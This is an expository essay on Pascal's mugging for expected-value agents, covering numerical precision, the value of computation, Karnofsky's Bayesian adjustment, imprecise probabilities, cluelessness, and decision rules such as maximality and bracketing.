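Bounding utility doesn't guarantee that an agent has a best policy. Yudkowsky imagined offering an agent that can hold at most one dollar's worth of utility 50 cents today, 75 cents if it waited until tomorrow, 87.5 cents the day after, and so on. The agent can always get more by waiting another day, but it gets nothing if it never stops waiting.

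Wyeth and Hutter (2025) use an almost identical example in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, where they extend AIXI from rewards to more general utility functions. These functions assign utility to complete histories of the agent's actions and observations. They show that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, meaning that as a history gets longer, the best and worst utilities still possible converge to the utility of the complete history. The example violates this condition because the agent could still collect nearly the full dollar however long it has waited, but waiting forever is worth nothing.

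In their setting, continuity also implies that utility is bounded. The agent has finitely many possible acts and observations at each step. If utility were unbounded, at least one first step would leave the range of possible utilities unbounded, then at least one second step after that, and so on. Together these steps would form a complete history along which the range stayed unbounded, which continuity rules out. Their wider class of utility functions is therefore consistent with de Blanc's theorems, and it excludes an agent that cares about 3^^^^3 deaths in proportion to their number, with no limit on how many there could be.

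Such an agent also needs a rule for handling the probability that the universal prior assigns to programs that stop making predictions. One option is to treat this probability as the chance that the agent dies, and to assign a utility to each history cut short. Wyeth and Hutter propose treating it as ignorance about what comes next. They then calculate a Choquet integral, which here equals the lowest expected utility across all ways of dividing the missing probability among possible continuations.

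The two interpretations can recommend different acts. In one of their examples, the agent can take a safe reward of 1 at every step or try for a reward of 2, where each try has a one-half probability of ending the interaction. The first step's reward is weighted by one half, and the weight halves at each later step. The safe policy is worth 1, and the risky one is worth 2/3 on the first interpretation, which treats an interruption as death. On the second, the agent assumes the worst continuation after each interruption. Since the smallest possible reward is 1, this adds another 2/3 to the risky policy, making it worth 4/3.

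Treating the missing probability as ignorance also makes the value easier to approximate. If the utility function is continuous and never negative, and can be approximated from below, then a program can approximate from below both the value of a computable policy and the value of the best possible policy. On the death interpretation, this generally fails when some rewards are negative. Wyeth and Hutter caution that their result doesn't directly improve on what Leike and Hutter already proved about computing approximations to AIXI's choices.

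## Deciding how much to compute, and what rounding does

Even an agent that considers only finitely many hypotheses has to calculate p+ − p− with limited numerical precision, using computing time it could spend on other things. Shortcuts that work well for everyday choices can accidentally determine the outcome of a Pascalian one.

### Rounding

Computers usually store numbers in double precision, which keeps 53 significant binary digits, or about 16 decimal digits. Rounding to this format can change a number by about one part in 10^16, so a probability near 10^-40 may be wrong by about 10^-56. With stakes of 10^100 units, the calculated residual may then be wrong by about 10^44 units.

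Rounding can hide a real difference. When the stranger's words favoured one hypothesis by one part in 10^50, the residual was 10^10 and the agent should have paid. In double precision, p+ and p− round to the same number, so the computed residual is zero and the agent refuses.

Rounding can also create a difference where there is none. Suppose three groups of programs contribute 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 to each hypothesis, in units of 10^-40, so that the two hypotheses cancel exactly. Double precision can't hold 0.1 exactly, just as decimal notation can't hold one third, and the total depends on the order of addition. Adding 0.1 and 0.2 first gives a total of 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. Using the first order for p+ and the second for p− leaves a residual of about 10^44 in favour of paying, and swapping the orders leaves the same amount in favour of refusing.

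The universal prior weights each program by a power of one half. Double precision stores these weights exactly, but adding a small enough weight to a much larger total doesn't change the total. Once a total includes a 133-bit program, for example, adding a program of more than 186 bits has no effect. Yet with the standard numbers, a single unbalanced program of up to 332 bits is enough to outweigh the five dollars. A machine that adds the shortest programs first therefore loses the contribution of every program from 187 to 332 bits long, and a 187-bit program alone is worth 5 × 10^43 units.

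Rounding also removes the five dollars' effect on the calculated D, because subtracting the cost of paying, 1, from 10^44 in double precision gives 10^44.

Larger stakes bring back Pascal's original difficulty. The largest number the format can hold is about 1.8 × 10^308, and the machine replaces anything much bigger with a symbol for infinity. If the stranger threatens 10^400 units of harm, both contributions become infinite, and subtracting one from the other gives "not a number". Any test of whether this result is greater or less than zero comes out false, so the program takes whichever action follows "otherwise". It refuses if the rule is "pay if D is greater than zero, otherwise refuse", but pays if the rule is "refuse if D is less than zero, otherwise pay".

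Using more digits fixes the arithmetic when the stakes are 10^100. The agent needs to compare the probabilities to one part in 10^60, which takes about 200 binary digits, and ordinary software can handle thousands. Stakes of 10^200 would take about 530 binary digits. For 3^^^^3, no computer could store enough digits. Extra digits also don't correct errors in the method that produced the two probabilities.

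Rounding is not a reliable form of cancellation, even when it produces the refusal a programmer wants. If an agent refuses because double precision returns zero, its refusal depends on the number format, and the same agent might pay after a hardware upgrade.

### Sampling and pruning

Many programs sample instead of adding up every possibility. They simulate possible futures at random, drawing likely ones more often, and average the utilities. With 10^12 samples, the chance of ever drawing an event of probability 10^-40 is about 10^-28. The agent will almost certainly draw neither the Pascalian hypothesis nor its opposite, so it will calculate that D is −1 and refuse.

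This estimate is still unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many runs. In the rare run that draws the event once, the agent estimates its probability as 10^-12 and its contribution as 10^88 units, when the true contribution is 10^60. Multiplying 10^88 by the 10^-28 chance of such a run gives the true 10^60. The agent would need about 10^160 samples to estimate each probability to one part in 10^60.

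Sampling stops protecting the agent once someone names the threat. A program may respond to the stranger's words by evaluating his hypothesis directly, which gives 10^60 units in favour of paying, while leaving the opposite hypothesis to the sampler, which gives zero. The program would then show the one-sided salience that Hiller and Hasan describe. In the comments on *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky accepted that a bounded reasoner can't consider every computation. But when Andrew raised the possibility that the sign was reversed, Yudkowsky thought it reasonable for a bounded mind to consider it, since "you did, after all." Considering both hypotheses removes the one-sidedness, but the agent must then compare them with a precision of one part in 10^60.

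Planning programs often save time by pruning. They lay out possible futures as a tree and stop following a branch when its probability falls below some limit, such as 10^-12. This removes both Pascalian hypotheses, but it can also remove ordinary dangers. If a planner divides a one-in-a-thousand risk of a crash into 10 billion equally likely versions that differ in time and place, each version has a probability of 10^-13, so the planner drops them all.

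A safer method is to drop a branch only if neither its best nor its worst possible result could change the choice. Game-playing programs can do this because no result is better than a win or worse than a loss. If utility is unbounded and nothing else limits the stakes, the agent can never be sure that a branch is safe to drop. Some philosophers defend ignoring probabilities below a threshold as a principle of rational choice, but a planner that does so only to save time has no such justification for its choice.

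### What another calculation is worth

Suppose the agent first calculates that the residual has a size of 10^44 but still considers both signs equally likely. If it has to choose now, the two possibilities average to zero and it should keep its five dollars. If it could learn the sign first, it would pay when the residual was positive, gaining about 10^44 units, and refuse when it was negative, losing nothing. Since each sign is equally likely, learning the sign is worth about 5 × 10^43 units. At five dollars a unit, that is more than the world economy would produce in 10^30 years at its present size.

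The statistician I. J. Good gave the general argument in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). An agent that chooses after seeing evidence can pick the best act for each possible result. On average, this can't be worse than picking a single act in advance, so free information never has negative expected value. Good also described a kind of rationality that takes into account the time and effort of thinking.

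Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this idea into a method for computer programs in *Do the Right Thing* (1991). They treat each computation as an act whose value is the expected improvement in the final choice minus the loss from the time it takes. The program stops when no further computation has positive value. A chess program would stop analysing if more analysis was unlikely to change its move, or if the moves it was still considering were about equally good.

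In the mugging, even a very unlikely improvement is worth pursuing. A computation with one chance in 10^40 of revealing the sign is worth 5,000 units, or $25,000. Deliberation is then itself a Pascalian gamble, and an agent that uses expected value to decide whether to keep calculating will do so for as long as it can.

If rounding is the only problem, the agent can stop after a few hundred digits, because they settle the answer. But if the uncertainty comes from programs the agent hasn't examined, there may be no good stopping point, because each further program could reverse the sign.

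The stranger may not wait while the agent calculates. Suppose the agent is 60 per cent confident that the residual is positive. Paying now is then worth 0.6 × 10^44 − 0.4 × 10^44, or 2 × 10^43 units. Learning the sign first would raise this to 6 × 10^43, so the agent should keep calculating as long as the chance of losing the offer by delaying is below two thirds. The five dollars and the electricity bill are too small to affect this decision.

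The comments on *Pascal's Mugging* include two opposite proposals about how much to think. One commenter suggested a "Chalmers prior", which directly fixes how much time an agent spends considering whether its world is a simulation. He named it after the philosopher David Chalmers, whom he had once heard give odds of about 10 per cent that it is. He argued that a mind needs the limit because it has finite resources and could think about such scenarios forever. Someone replied that processing time is critical for any bounded reasoner, but doubted that the limit solved this problem.

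The doubt seems right, because a time limit determines when the agent stops but not what it should do with its running totals. If the agent acts on them, its choice depends on where the search happened to stop. Setting them to zero requires a further rule that the limit does not justify.

Another commenter suggested that even without a threat, an agent that maximises utility might have to "devote substantial resources" to searching for improbable events with enormous effects. This follows more directly from the value of computation. In a different comment, someone warned that societies which put too much into preventing disasters such as divine wrath had fallen to famine or to their neighbours' raids. Most people would find that a good reason to limit the search, but an agent with unbounded utility would count a famine as a loss only to the extent that it ended the search or changed the chance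 of an enormous outcome.

### Estimating a calculation that nobody has done

An agent that stops early needs an estimate of what it would have found. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) describes a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before proving or disproving them. The method treats each probability as the price of a bet that pays one dollar if the statement is true, and sets the prices so that no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

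Suppose each statement in a series says that some distant digit of pi is a 7. If a tenth of the statements are true, and no efficient strategy can find a pattern in which ones, the method's probabilities for them approach one tenth. It can reach such estimates long before anyone calculates the digits. Similarly, an agent might face a long series of comparisons between computable approximations to p+ and p−. If each is larger half the time, and no efficient strategy can predict which, the probability that p+ is larger approaches one half. This gives an agent a better reason to treat two uncomputed quantities alike than a lack of arguments does.

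But the guarantee applies only in the limit and gives no useful rate of convergence. The method would still satisfy the definition if its first trillion sets of prices were replaced with arbitrary ones. So an agent that has to answer one stranger now learns nothing definite from the guarantee about how accurate its current estimate is.

The agent would also need extraordinary accuracy. If the residual is 10^44 units in size and the method gives a probability of 0.5001 that it is positive, the expected residual is 2 × 10^40 units and the agent should pay. If the method gives exactly one half, the agent should refuse to pay for now, but learning the sign is still worth 5 × 10^43 units, so the estimate doesn't remove the reason to finish the calculation.

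### Correcting an estimate for its own error

An agent could trust an estimate less because of its error, instead of trying to remove the error. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He was criticising donors who multiply several guesses together and act on the result as if it were the true value of a donation.

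He illustrated the correction with a website that ranks beers. The site added ten imaginary reviews, at the average score of 3.66 stars, to each beer's real ones. A beer with three five-star reviews scores about 3.97, while one with a hundred five-star reviews scores about 4.88. Three reviews are weak evidence that a beer is exceptional, so its score stays close to the average.

For charities and threats, Karnofsky used a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, for the prior value of an action, and another for the error in the estimate. Bayes' rule then gives an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by one divided by its variance, which is the square of its standard deviation. Let the prior have a mean of 0 and a variance of v. Let the estimate be X, with an error whose standard deviation is also X, so that the true value could easily be 0 or 2X. The estimate's weight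 is 1/X² and the prior's is 1/v, so

corrected value = (X × 1/X²) / (1/v + 1/X²) = vX / (v + X²)

With v equal to 1, as in Karnofsky's example, the results are:

| Estimate X | Corrected value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.099 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 10^60 | 10^-60 |

Once X is larger than the prior's standard deviation, a bigger claim is worth less. On this account, a threat to harm one person should count for more than a threat to harm 100, which should count for more than a threat to harm 3^^^3.

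Karnofsky contrasted this with the common practice of assuming that an estimate of X has a 99.99 per cent chance of being completely wrong. Even that seemingly cautious discount leaves a value of at least 0.0001X, which a mugger can make as large as he likes by raising X. The corrected value, by contrast, can never exceed half the prior's standard deviation.

In the standard example, the threat taken alone has an estimated value of 10^60 units. For the corrected value to exceed the 1 unit the agent would give up, v would have to be more than about 10^60, a standard deviation of about 10^30 units. Nobody's experience of ordinary actions suggests a spread nearly that wide.

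Independent evidence makes the correction smaller. If n independent estimates all give X, each with an error of X, their average has a variance of X²/n. With v equal to 1, the corrected value is then nX/(n + X²). For an X of 10, a hundred such estimates raise the corrected value from 0.099 to 5. For an X of 10^60, it would take 10^120 estimates to reach half the claimed value.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who worked with the charity group Giving What We Can, replied in the comments that Karnofsky was criticising a way of calculating expected value, not the aim of maximising it. Dario Amodei, who had worked out the mathematics for the post, thought the practical question was just as important. He compared relying on explicit expected values to explaining the Second World War by simulating every elementary particle on Earth, which would be valid in principle but impossible to compute. He thought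 rough rules and intuition may come closer to the right answer than a calculation that omits most of the information.

### How the correction depends on the prior

The correction is meant for an estimate that does not yet include the agent's prior. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a reply to Karnofsky, warns that applying it to a figure that already reflects a prior counts the prior twice. If the agent Yudkowsky described could finish its sum, the result would already be its posterior expected value, and there would be nothing to correct. The correction applies only to an agent that has a rough approximation of that sum and some independent idea of how large the error might be.

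The prior's shape matters even more than its width. A normal distribution gives extreme values almost no probability. At ten standard deviations from the mean, the curve is about 10^-22 times as high as at the mean. The reply gives the example of a coin that always lands heads if some enormous opportunity is real and is fair if it isn't. Most people would start to believe in the opportunity after a few dozen heads in a row. With Karnofsky's normal prior, it would take more than 7,000 heads to make a value 100 standard deviations out as likely as a value of zero.

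A simplified case shows how a heavier tail reverses the correction. Suppose the true value is either X or 0, as in the reply's own model of charities that try to prevent human extinction. The estimate is again X, with a normal error of standard deviation X. A true value of X makes this estimate about 1.65 times as likely as a true value of 0 does. If q is the small prior probability that the value is X, the corrected value is therefore about 1.65 × q × X. The result depends on how quickly q falls as X grows:

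| Prior probability q | Corrected value for X = 10^4 | Corrected value for X = 10^60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/X² | 0.000165 | 1.65 × 10^-60 |
| 1/X | about 1.65 | about 1.65 |
| 1/√X | about 164 | 1.65 × 10^30 |

In the first row, larger claims are worth less. In the last row, the correction removes most of the claimed value, but a mugger can still win by naming a larger number.

Ord had objected that neither a normal nor a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve, was right for the mugging. Karnofsky answered that he found these distributions more reasonable for such cases than Ord did, and that most of his argument did not depend on them. According to the reply, the crucial question is whether the prior probability of an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises. He expected his conclusions to hold for any reasonable prior that meets this condition,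 and expected any prior that doesn't meet it to have "major strange and problematic implications".

The universal prior fails the test, as the reply points out, and de Blanc's theorems are an example of the strange implications. Karnofsky's correction does not protect an agent that uses this prior, however rough the agent's estimates are. The correction works only if the agent already has a prior that makes enormous stakes improbable enough, and a designer has to justify that prior separately.

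The reply also argues that a prior can pass the test without settling practical cases. In its example, the chance that a charity saves at least 1,000 lives per million dollars is one in 1,000, and the chance that it saves at least 100,000 is one in a million. Ordinary evidence can overcome even the second set of odds. You can recognise a friend at once in a foreign city, though the prior odds against that particular face belonging to someone you know may be billions to one. This seems a fair defence of charities that can produce such evidence, but the stranger in the mugging offers no comparable evidence.

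Karnofsky also assumed that the error grows in proportion to the claim. Jeffrey Sanford Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022) instead considers errors in the probability. It continues Bostrom's dialogue with a friend, Arnauld, who advises Pascal to plan for future muggings while allowing for his own mistakes. In the first model, a mugger's true chance of honesty is equally likely to be 10^-16 or 10^-20, and Pascal can't tell which. Whatever he guesses, he should plan with the average, about 5 × 10^-17. The mugger always offers a reward that would be worth 1.5 wallets in expectation if Pascal's guess were right.

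If Pascal guesses 10^-16, the offer is worth about 0.75 wallets after allowing for mistakes, so he should plan to refuse. If he guesses 10^-20, the mugger has to promise 10,000 times as much, and the offer is worth about 7,500 wallets. Pascal should therefore refuse the mugger who seems more honest and pay the one who seems less honest.

Arnauld then tries a model in which Pascal is as likely to overestimate a small probability tenfold as to underestimate it tenfold. The overestimates add more to the average than the underestimates take away, which gives Pascal a reason to scale down his expected values. But for any given estimate, he divides by a fixed number. The mugger can multiply the reward by a larger number without changing Pascal's estimate of the mugger's honesty, so Russell concludes that some extreme offers would still succeed.

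## Choosing when only a range of probabilities is justified

Russell's Pascal could average two possible values for a mugger's honesty because the model made them equally likely. An agent facing Yudkowsky's stranger has no such values to average. It has no proof that p+ equals p−, and nobody has measured the evidence that might make one larger than the other. A third answer is that the agent's evidence supports only a range of probabilities, rather than equality or any particular difference between p+ and p−.

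### Belief as a set of probability functions

Evidence sometimes supports a single probability. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, gives the example of a biased coin that has landed heads in 83 per cent of thousands of tosses, with no pattern in the results. Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis, in *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, describe a harder case, in which an unfamiliarly shaped object has sides marked A and B. A standard Bayesian assigns a precise probability to it landing on A next, but it is hard to see what evidence would favour 0.5 over 0.4 or 0.6.

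Imprecise probability represents an agent's beliefs with a set of probability functions, each of which assigns one number to every hypothesis. The set contains all the functions that the evidence supports equally well, and the agent considers one hypothesis more likely than another only if every function gives it a higher probability. The agent suspends judgement between the functions. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, stresses that the resulting range of probabilities is not a margin of error around a number that more thought would reveal.

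For the mugging, the set might include a function for each reference machine that the agent has no reason to reject, and for each defensible view of how beings outside the simulation treat people who pay. Suppose that, as a result, p+ and p− can each lie anywhere from 0.5 × 10^-40 to 1.5 × 10^-40, in any combination. With the standard stakes of 10^100 and a cost of 1:

p+ − p− runs from −10^-40 to 10^-40

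D runs from about −10^60 to about 10^60

Narrowing the range does not help much. If research shrank the range of p+ − p− by a factor of 10^50, D would still run from about −10^10 to 10^10. The agent gets a verdict only if the whole range of p+ − p− lies on one side of c/N, which is 10^-100.

### Unforeseeable consequences

Philosophers have debated a similar problem about everyday acts. In 2000, James Lenman used this problem to argue against consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a reply with the same title as Lenman's paper, summarises his argument as follows. We have no idea what our acts will lead to in the long run, so we have no idea what reasons consequentialism gives us. But an adequate ethical theory must guide us, so consequentialism is inadequate.

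In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves explains why the long run matters even for trivial acts. If you stop to help an old lady across the road, you slightly delay other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A delay of seconds can change which child they have, and everything that child does is partly a consequence of your stopping. Greaves denies that these effects will actually cancel out. If each effect is equally likely to add or subtract one unit, the total of a million effects will be about 800 units from zero on average, and that distance grows with the number of effects. Together, these effects will almost certainly matter more than the help itself.

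An agent who maximises expected value can accept this and still help. For any story in which helping the old lady leads to an extra dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. Greaves argues that the agent should give the two stories exactly equal probabilities, so the unforeseeable effects add nothing to the difference in expected value between helping and not helping.

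Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, which gives inconsistent answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities. Greaves grants that the unrestricted principle is false, but argues that people can't do without some version of it. Interpreting a medical trial, for example, requires a prior, and statisticians usually start with one that treats the possibilities evenly. She can't yet say which restricted version is correct, but thinks it clearly covers the case of the old lady. Mason, in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, similarly holds that we can't defend the principle independently but need it for practical reasoning.

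Greaves calls such cases simple. In a complex case, an agent has some reasons to think that one act will tend to have much better unforeseeable consequences, other reasons to think the same of the alternative, and no clear way to weigh them. Her main example is a charity that distributes bednets to prevent malaria. Charity evaluators count the young children whose lives the nets save. But saving them also affects the size of the population, and there are reasonable arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments differ in kind, so the agent can't match each one with an equally plausible counterpart, as it could with the stories about the dictator.

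### Which kind of case the mugging is

Greaves does not discuss the mugging, but it fits her description of a complex case. People tend to carry out threats, which is some reason to pay, but an agent known to pay may attract worse threats, which is some reason to refuse. The first reason comes from experience of ordinary people and the second from speculation about motives, so swapping "pay" and "refuse" does not turn one into the other. The agent also has no record it can use to weigh them.

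Every story about typing QWERTYUIOP has a counterpart with the acts reversed, so this looks like a simple case, and Greaves's argument supports giving the two stories equal probabilities. However, *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails. Enormous stakes make this a serious worry, because every probability function in the agent's set would have to treat typing and not typing exactly alike. An agent that accepts only symmetrical priors meets this condition, but one that accepts every reference machine does not, and so has no verdict even on whether to type QWERTYUIOP.

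### Adding a small benefit

"Equal" and "impossible to compare" both describe an agent with no preference, but a small change to one of the options tells them apart. Suppose the stranger at first asks for nothing except that the agent say yes. Then add five dollars to one side or the other:

| | Exact cancellation | No comparison possible |
|---|---|---|
| Saying yes is free | D = 0, either act will do | D runs from −10^60 to 10^60, no verdict |
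| Saying yes costs five dollars | D = −1, refuse | No verdict |
| Saying yes earns five dollars | D = 1, say yes | No verdict |

If the enormous contributions cancel exactly, the five dollars determines the choice. If the agent can't compare them, the five dollars moves both ends of the range by only 1 unit, so zero stays well inside it. Only a benefit of about 10^60 units would then determine the choice.

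The test also helps identify what someone already believes. A person who would happily type QWERTYUIOP for five dollars is treating the two stories as equal. Hiller and Hasan's reason for keeping the wallet is the money in it, and that reason works only in the middle column.

DiGiovanni calls the behaviour in the right-hand column "insensitivity to mild sweetening" and shows that it applies to evidence as well as money. In his example, someone can't tell whether a pause in AI development would raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, and gives some weight to an open letter with nearly 34,000 signatures in favour of a pause. If the letter reaches 40,000 signatures, a pause looks slightly better under every function in the person's set, but it may still look worse than not pausing under some. Likewise, if the stranger repeated his threat under oath, paying might look better under every function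 but still no better than refusing under some.

### Hypotheses the agent has not thought of

An agent with limited computing power also has to allow for hypotheses it has never considered, a problem DiGiovanni calls unawareness. In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, part of a 2025 series of posts, he argues that people who want to do the most good for everyone can't conceive of many of the relevant futures and describe the rest too coarsely to give them exact values. He proposes calculating an act's expected value for every plausible way of filling in the details, which gives a range of expected values.

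DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, sets out the argument in three premises:

1. To prefer one act to another for the sake of everyone's good, we must have grounds to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it a higher expected value.
2. If we understand the consequences too coarsely, we have no grounds to expect this of either act, or to expect a tie.
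3. We do understand them that coarsely, whichever two acts we compare.

The conclusion is that impartial concern for consequences never justifies preferring one act to another. Other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide us.

William MacAskill's answer, which DiGiovanni quotes, is that the unknown harms and benefits of an act cancel out in expectation. DiGiovanni replies that not knowing which are greater doesn't make them exactly equal, and that discovering a new possibility should change what we expect of those we haven't discovered. A commenter on *Cluelessness* objected that we should then update in the direction of the new information and act on the result. DiGiovanni answered that the information suggests several directions and that it is unclear what the overall update should be.

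*A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* tries to reach the idealised verdict indirectly, by deferring to a better-informed evaluator. Deference helps little in the mugging. The agent can be fairly sure that an evaluator who knew the facts about the simulation would care about far more than five dollars if the powers were real, but the agent doesn't know whether the evaluator would then pay or refuse.

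More computing power should reduce unawareness. Once an agent had examined every program, no newly discovered program could reverse its answer, but the agent would still have to choose a prior.

### Whether an ideal agent would have sharp probabilities

Elga argues that perfectly rational agents always have perfectly sharp probabilities, using a variant of the Dutch book argument. To see the kind of problem that ranges can cause, suppose an agent's probability for some claim runs from 0.1 to 0.8. Someone offers it a bet that wins 3 units if the claim is false and loses 2 if it is true, and then a second bet that wins 3 if the claim is true and loses 2 if it is false. Together the bets guarantee a gain of 1 unit. But each has a negative expected value at some probability in the range, so the agent may turn both down. An agent with a single probability would always accept at least one.

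The agent can avoid this loss by planning for both bets together and keeping to the plan, much as Arntzenius and colleagues recommended for McGee's endless series. DiGiovanni points out that a related argument against incomparable options assumes "decision-tree separability", roughly that an agent should choose at each point without regard to what it did before. He finds this assumption much less plausible than the first premise of his own argument.

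Even if Elga is right, his conclusion does not determine what the probabilities should be. Two agents with the same evidence could each have sharp probabilities, one with p+ larger by a tenth and the other with p− larger by a tenth, and make opposite choices with enormous confidence. Greaves describes a sceptic who accepts this and holds that each agent settles on its own probabilities by whatever means, then maximises expected value as usual. Greaves allows that the sceptic may be right in the end. In the mugging, whatever led the agent to its probabilities would then determine its choice.

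Greater computing power does not remove this problem. An appendix to *Should you go with your best guess?*, written almost entirely by Jesse Clifton, considers agents that can instantly work out the expected utility of any policy from a given prior. It remains open whether any principle singles out one prior for them to use. In the earlier example, the residual was 5 × 10^59 on machine A and −5 × 10^59 on machine B. Unlimited computation makes both figures exact, but it does not determine which machine to use or provide observations of how beings outside the simulation behave.

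The agent could average the two machines' results, but it would need a weight for each. With equal weights the residual is zero and the agent refuses, but with a weight of 50.01 per cent on machine A the residual is 10^56 and the agent pays. DiGiovanni argues that whatever made the original probabilities indeterminate usually makes these weights indeterminate too.

A more practical defence of precision is that skilled forecasters do better than chance when they give exact probabilities for political events. DiGiovanni accepts that these probabilities can be informative, but knows of no evidence that forecasters benefit from using arbitrarily many decimal places. The mugging requires a comparison accurate to one part in 10^60.

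Another argument against sharp probabilities is that they make an agent too confident in itself. *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision* discusses a class of problems, described by Gordon Belot, that no method of forming beliefs seems likely to get right. Yet a Bayesian with sharp probabilities must be certain, before such a problem begins, of getting it right. The argument does not extend neatly to Bayesians who use sets of probability functions.

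### What different rules tell the agent to do

An agent with a set of probability functions needs a rule for choosing when those functions rank acts differently. Under the rule DiGiovanni calls maximality, an act is permissible unless some other act has a higher expected value under every function in the set. Paying the stranger has the higher expected value under some functions and refusing does under others, so the agent may do either. DiGiovanni suggests that it then choose for reasons other than total consequences. For instance, it could refuse because it has a rule against giving in to threats. An agent that cares only about total utility has no such reasons.

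Greaves considers two alternatives. The first is a stricter rule that permits an act only if no function in the set ranks another act higher, so neither paying nor refusing is permissible. On the second, it is indeterminate whether either act is permissible. Greaves thinks the second view best explains why hard choices feel uncomfortable. Buridan's ass, which starved between two equally good options, could have picked either one, but an agent in a complex case does not know that its options are equally good.

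Maximality can also permit an act that no function ranks first. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report on a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. Elliott Thornley won with an essay that used this fact. Suppose the agent could hand the stranger a banknote torn in half. Paying is worth 10 under one function and −10 under another, in units of 10^59 and compared with refusing, while the torn note is worth 4 and −6. The torn note is never best, but maximality permits it because neither paying nor refusing beats it under both functions. Tossing a coin to decide between paying and refusing is worth 5 and −5, which beats the torn note under both. Thornley concluded that some preferences are justified after all, which here would rule out the torn note but not paying or refusing. Clifton, one of the judges, liked the argument but thought that being best under a single function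 was very weak support for an act.

Other rules do choose between paying and refusing, by comparing particular points in the range. A worst-case rule judges each act by its lowest expected value under any of the probability functions. A regret rule finds the most by which each act could fall short of the other, and chooses the act for which that amount is smaller. Magnus Vinding explored comparing the midpoints of the two acts' ranges. One of his measures divides the difference between the midpoints by half the combined width of the two ranges, which gives a degree of preference.

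The table applies these rules to the earlier ranges, and then to the same ranges with the upper limit of p+ raised from 1.5 × 10^-40 to 1.6 × 10^-40. The last row is for a rule that sets aside comparisons with no verdict.

| Rule | Equal ranges | Upper limit of p+ raised |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality | Either | Either |
| Worst case | Refuse, by 1 unit | Pay, by about 10^59 units |
| Smallest possible regret | Refuse, by 2 units | Pay, by about 10^59 units |
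| Midpoints | Refuse, to a degree of 10^-60 | Pay, to a degree of about 0.05 |
| Bracketing | Refuse | Refuse |

The three rules in the middle agree with common sense only when the two ranges match almost perfectly, and the agent can't justify matching limits any better than it could justify matching probabilities. DiGiovanni concedes that the limits of any such range are somewhat arbitrary. This matters little under maximality, because both acts remain permissible when a limit moves slightly, but the same small move can reverse the choice under the other three rules.

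The last rule in the table comes from *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025). The paper develops two versions of the intuition that an agent should set aside consequences about which it is clueless. Bottom-up bracketing sets aside each person for whom it is indeterminate which act is better, then adds up the effects on the rest. Top-down bracketing uses the largest groups of people for whom the total effect determines which act is better.

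Suppose the 10^100 units of harm would be spread over a vast number of victims. For each victim, it is indeterminate whether paying is better, so the bottom-up version leaves them all out. Only the agent's own loss remains, so the agent refuses to pay. The top-down version gives the same result. It is indeterminate whether paying is better for any group made up only of victims. For a group that includes the agent, this is determinate only if the harm to the other members totals less than 10^40 units, and in every such group the agent's five dollars outweighs the possible harm to the others.

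Bostrom's mugger is a harder case, because he promises the reward to Pascal himself. If the agent treats each person as a unit, it has to set Pascal aside along with his wallet, and nobody is left to consider. Dividing his life into moments would help, since the Pascal of today definitely loses the wallet. DiGiovanni, who also judged the competition, finds moments more plausible units than whole persons. The rule's result therefore depends on how one divides up the beneficiaries. In *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, a defence of the person-by-person version, Andreas Mogensen, the third judge, raised a similar worry about Impartial Partially (2026), because its results may depend on how one identifies the same person in different outcomes.

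Kollin and colleagues also acknowledge that the bottom-up version can recommend an act that turns out worse than the alternative in every possible state of the world. They acknowledge too that both versions can rank acts in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A, but argue that a natural extension to sequences of choices prevents anyone from exploiting this.

Critics of maximality complain that it permits too much. Mogensen argues that it can't rank a charity that distributes bednets above one that grants wishes to sick children, because reasonable probability functions disagree about the long-term effects. DiGiovanni replies that the rule still works for ordinary goals. If you want to avoid terrible injury, no plausible function favours wandering blindly in the road over using the pavement. He suggests blaming the ambitious goal of promoting everyone's good, not the rule. But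 an agent that considers 10^100 units of possible harm when judging every act may be unable to rule out even the road, because walking there could be better for the imagined victims according to some function in its set. If the agent gave those units less weight, it could rule out the road without new evidence.

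## Limiting how much the remaining difference can count

The residual is a difference in probability multiplied by a stake. A designer can shrink it by lowering the probabilities or the stakes, or can replace the rule that multiplies them. To compare these changes, suppose the agent has sharp probabilities, where p+ is 10^-40 and p− is one per cent lower. If N is 10^100 and c is 1, the residual is 10^58, so an agent that maximises expected value pays.

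### Making large stakes improbable

In the comments on *Pascal's Mugging*, Robin Hanson suggested that one person's claims should tell us very little about whether vast numbers of people will come to harm. Vassar added that this was easy to prove, and Yudkowsky answered "Aha!" If 3^^^^3 people exist, they can't all have sole control over whether the others live, so almost everyone in such a world is a possible victim rather than the person with the choice. Yudkowsky later called the resulting reduction in probability a leverage penalty.

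Suppose each person's fate depends on at most one other person's decision. A population of M people then contains at most M such dependencies. Someone who decides the fate of N people accounts for N of them, so there can be at most M/N such deciders, and a randomly chosen person has at most a 1/N chance of being one. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky allows for shared responsibility and for several decisions that each affect the same person, which raises the limit to 100/N.

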